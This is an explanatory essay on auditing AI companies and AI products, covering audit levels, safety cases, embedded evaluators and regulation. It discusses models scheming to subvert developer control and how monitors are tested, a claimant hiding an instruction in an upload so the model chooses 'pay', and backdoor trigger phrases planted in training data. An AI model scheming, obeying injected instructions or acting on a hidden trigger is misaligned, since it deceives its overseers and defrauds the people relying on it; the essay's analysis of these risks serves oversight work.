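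AAL-3 also calls for someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit, and for comprehensive research on the models' internals, though such research can't yet rule out a hidden objective. AAL-4 would add checks on the hardware, including destroying sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the US and China. They consider AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible today, and their projected dates assume that significant investment starts soon.

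Money is probably a smaller obstacle for the developers. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that Illinois will require to be audited. The higher levels depend on methods that don't exist yet and on auditors who are already scarce.

### What an auditor checks in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and supports each one with evidence. An auditor checks whether the evidence is genuine, whether it supports its claim, and whether the smaller claims would together establish the main one. At AAL-2, auditors verify most or all parts of a company's safety cases, and at AAL-3 they directly verify everything material.

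Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about whether its model would try to subvert the company's control over it:

1. Training didn't give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
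4. The company would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

An auditor could check the first claim by looking for training tasks on which the model scored higher by cheating or hiding something. For the second, the auditor would need to know how hard the testers tried and whether the model recognized the tests. The auditor could check the fourth by planting examples of subversive reasoning among ordinary transcripts and counting how many the company's monitor catches.

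That count also affects the third claim. Suppose the monitor found no subversion in a million independent internal runs. If the monitor catches all subversion, the rule of three puts the true rate below about 3 in a million. If it catches only half of the planted examples, the limit rises to about 6 in a million. Neither result justifies the word "never", and both assume that real subversion is as easy to spot as the planted examples.

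An auditor can sometimes find a serious fault just by following the argument. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had cited an internal survey about how staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it.

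Specialists disagree about whether companies' claims are ready for this kind of checking. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. Cotra considers it premature to talk of auditing loss-of-control risk and says that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra would prefer outsiders to work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risks, gathering new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible.

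The two approaches can work together. Apollo's four claims are more precise than "our model is safe", and an investigator could treat each as a hypothesis. But an auditor would still have to decide what counts as "strong" testing, and a company could satisfy all four claims even if its model helps criminals.

### Promises kept and promises that are good enough

Illinois's auditors will check whether a company follows its own published safety framework, but they won't necessarily have to judge whether the framework is adequate. Suppose a developer promises to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, and not to release one that poses an "unacceptable" risk. If it tests a model with 50 easy questions and its managers then judge the risk acceptable, it has still kept its promise, and the auditor will find a test report and meeting minutes that show this.

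This kind of audit also gives companies a reason to promise less. A cautious company that breaks one of 40 detailed commitments would get a worse report than a careless company that keeps all three of its vague ones.

To judge whether the promises are sufficient, an auditor needs a standard that the company didn't write. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors compare companies with regulations and industry best practice as well as with their own policies. Best practice only partly solves the problem, because if every developer monitors its internal agents badly, even the best may be inadequate. Nobody has settled how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, so two competent auditors could examine the same evidence and disagree. A state can much more easily make a company keep its promises than make it promise enough.

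The two kinds of audit can also reach different conclusions about the same models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An auditor who looked only at the level of risk might not have mentioned the threshold, and one who looked only at the threshold might have made the situation seem more dangerous than METR thought it was.

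### Evaluators inside the company

An *embedded evaluator* works inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access but belongs to another organization. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this arrangement and called on its competitors to do the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

Anthropic's first announced partner was the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 18 September 2026) reports that both firms expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It also acknowledges that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so outsiders would want to know how much of that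 work involves Anthropic's models before treating Accenture as independent.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published the same day, proposed some of the missing standards. Its more than 100 signatories want evaluators to have no other significant business with the company and no pay that depends on their findings. They also want several evaluation organizations at each company, protection from retaliation, and the same access as highly privileged employees. Companies could redact findings only temporarily and only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy. The forum also has a more formal standard, AEF-1. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" that needs a more detailed successor.

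Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the right to redact some sensitive findings. But Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. A review that METR published on 20 October was done under earlier, more restrictive terms. Anthropic could have blocked its publication or redacted any part, but did neither (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

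Critics worry that embedded evaluators will become too close to the companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of those companies' staff. SE Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

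METR's published criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports are evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. But embedded evaluators still lack the authority of the supervisors who work inside banks, to whom Amodei compared them. A bank can't remove a government supervisor, but until a law gives evaluators a right to stay, an AI company can end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

Redactions have already been a problem in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment where they would most want to check it, which falls well short of Cotra's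 aim of letting readers form their own view.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern if faster AI development is part of the risk, but the redactions also protect the company's commercial lead. METR at least had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and that METR's conclusions depended on them. In a separate review in March, METR (2026) read the original version of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them. A second evaluator with access to the same evidence could provide a further check, and a regulator could receive the full report.

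OpenAI followed on 16 November, signing agreements with four outside assessors for a first phase of embedded evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

### Rules for uses and rules for developers

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) combines audits of companies and uses in a three-layer scheme. A *governance audit* examines the developer's procedures and who is responsible for what. A *model audit* tests the model after its initial training but before release. An *application audit* examines a product built on the model, including whether it does its job and how it affects people over time.

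The results of each audit inform the others. If a model audit finds that a model often misreads Polish, the auditor of a Polish insurer's product knows to test for that. If customers complain about the product, the developer's next governance audit can check whether the developer dealt with them.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues think that rules should target uses and impacts rather than general-purpose models, because people can adapt such a model to so many purposes. A hospital and a law firm may use the same model, but their products can harm different people in different ways, and an auditor would need different experts to judge each one.

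In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for regulating large developers instead. Some dangers arise during training, before anyone has chosen a use for the model. For instance, a model might learn to deceive people, and its eventual users would have little ability to detect the deception. Making users responsible is especially unhelpful if the model might defraud them.

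Other dangers don't involve a customer. A spy might steal a secret training method, or a developer might use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with two models, a capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Each might look acceptable in its own audit, but together they could pose a serious risk.

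They also warn that rules for specific uses of AI can affect far more people than intended. A 2025 Texas bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that influences decisions about jobs, insurance and other services. The bill's wording was so broad that a business might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's *entity-based regulation* would apply to a company because of its own characteristics, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced AI. The list of such companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models. Illinois combines training compute with revenue, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think a hybrid of this kind could be a sensible intermediate step.

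Entity-based rules could miss dangerous models from smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this and say they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread widely. Their proposal wouldn't replace every rule about uses, and it excludes narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims. Auditors need to look both at the insurer, where its unfair decisions are easiest to find, and at the developer, where it is easier to investigate a tendency to deceive that the model picked up in training.

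### A frontier model that only sorts insurance claims

Suppose an insurer uses a frontier model only to read each claim and choose "pay", "ask for documents" or "send to an adjuster". The model has no tools or memory, and a short program blocks any output except those three labels.

These limits remove most of what makes a frontier model hard to audit. The model may contain a lot of information about pathogens, but this product can't give any of it to a claimant, so the insurer's auditor doesn't have to test for that. The auditor does have to read the program that blocks other outputs, which should be short enough to check completely.

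The insurer's old claims also provide realistic tests with known outcomes. Suppose the insurer says that the model delays fewer than 3% of simple, valid claims. The auditor draws 5,000 such claims at random, and the model delays 100 of them, or 2%. The margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points, so the result supports the insurer's statement. At 3,000 tokens per claim and $5 per million tokens, the test costs $75, and the auditor can afford to repeat it for every new version of the model. With enough claims, the auditor can also compare delays across groups of customers.

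But the "known outcomes" are the decisions of past adjusters. If those adjusters were too suspicious of claims from certain neighborhoods, a model that copied them would still score well. To catch this, the auditor would need experts to review some of the old decisions.

A dishonest claimant could also hide an instruction in an uploaded document, telling the model to choose "pay". The old claims probably contain few such instructions, so a random sample can't show how often this would work. The auditor can try many hidden instructions, but not all of them. The insurer could limit the loss from any one attack by allowing automatic payment only for claims under $1,000, though the auditor still wouldn't know how often attacks succeed.

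The auditor cannot rule out some risks. Someone may have planted text in the training data that makes the model misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase, and the insurer has no access to that data. The developer may also replace the model without notice unless the contract prevents it. The audit covers only the use the insurer described. If staff start treating "send to an adjuster" as a sign of fraud, or use the same model to write rejection letters, the insurer needs a new audit.

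### Replacing the frontier model with a smaller one

The insurer could instead train a small model only on its own claims. This would help with the problems that random samples miss, though it wouldn't make the ordinary error rate easier to measure.

The insurer would hold the weights, so nobody could change the model without the insurer knowing. The auditor could use the weights to search for inputs that cause mistakes. If the model reads only form fields, such as the amount and the type of policy, a claimant has nowhere to hide a written instruction. The auditor might even be able to prove a simple rule, for example that increasing the amount claimed never makes automatic payment more likely.

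The drawback is that a model limited to form fields can't use photos, repair bills or a claimant's explanation of what happened. The insurer would also have to retrain it when a policy changes, whereas a frontier model might only need a new instruction. Suppose the frontier model missorts 2% of claims and the small model 4%. With 100,000 claims a year, switching to the small model would cause 2,000 more mistakes. The insurer would have to weigh those mistakes against rarer failures, such as the frontier model following a hidden instruction, whose frequency nobody can measure well.

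The insurer could also let the small model sort only the claims it classifies with high confidence. This makes the system easier to test but requires more staff time. If the model sorts 70,000 claims with a 1% error rate, it makes 700 mistakes. Adjusters have to read the other 30,000 claims, which takes 10,000 hours at 20 minutes each.

Replacing a model with a simple one makes most sense when the important facts already fit in a table, because Rudin's evidence suggests that simple models lose little accuracy on that kind of data. Replacement makes much less sense for claims that depend on long medical records. A company that uses a frontier model as a general research assistant has no single task to train a replacement for.

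### Small models can still be dangerous

A narrow model can be dangerous if it is good at a dangerous task. *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) used Evo, a family of models trained on DNA sequences, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of about 300 designs tested in the laboratory, 16 produced working viruses.

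Those viruses don't infect people, and Evo's developers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. But the developers have published the models' weights, so someone else could try to train the missing knowledge back in. Although the model's task is easy to define, an auditor couldn't safely check whether the retraining had worked by repeating the laboratory experiment with human viruses, because the experiment could create the danger the auditor is trying to prevent.

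The compute thresholds would also miss a model like this. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. By the usual rule of thumb, training it took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the thresholds in the EU and Illinois, whose rules cover only general-purpose models anyway. That training run would have exceeded the threshold of 10²³ operations that President Biden's order, since revoked, set for biological models.

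A small general-purpose model can also gain abilities from a larger one by training on its answers, a method called *distillation*. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), using about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its large R1 model. The smallest resulting model has 1.5 billion parameters, but it solved 29% of the problems on a US mathematics competition exam, compared with 9% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that legislators would have to decide whether to count the computing used to generate a small model's training examples toward its compute total.

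If the insurer chose a distilled chatbot as its smaller model, it would get some of the benefits of holding the weights, but the chatbot could still write code and discuss chemistry. The insurer would need to restrict the chatbot's inputs and outputs to make the system testable, as it would with a frontier model.

Auditing developers or uses also does little to stop misuse once anyone can download a hazardous model. The developer can't take back the copies, and somebody who plans to misuse one won't hire an auditor. Auditors therefore have to look for those hazards before the developer publishes the weights.
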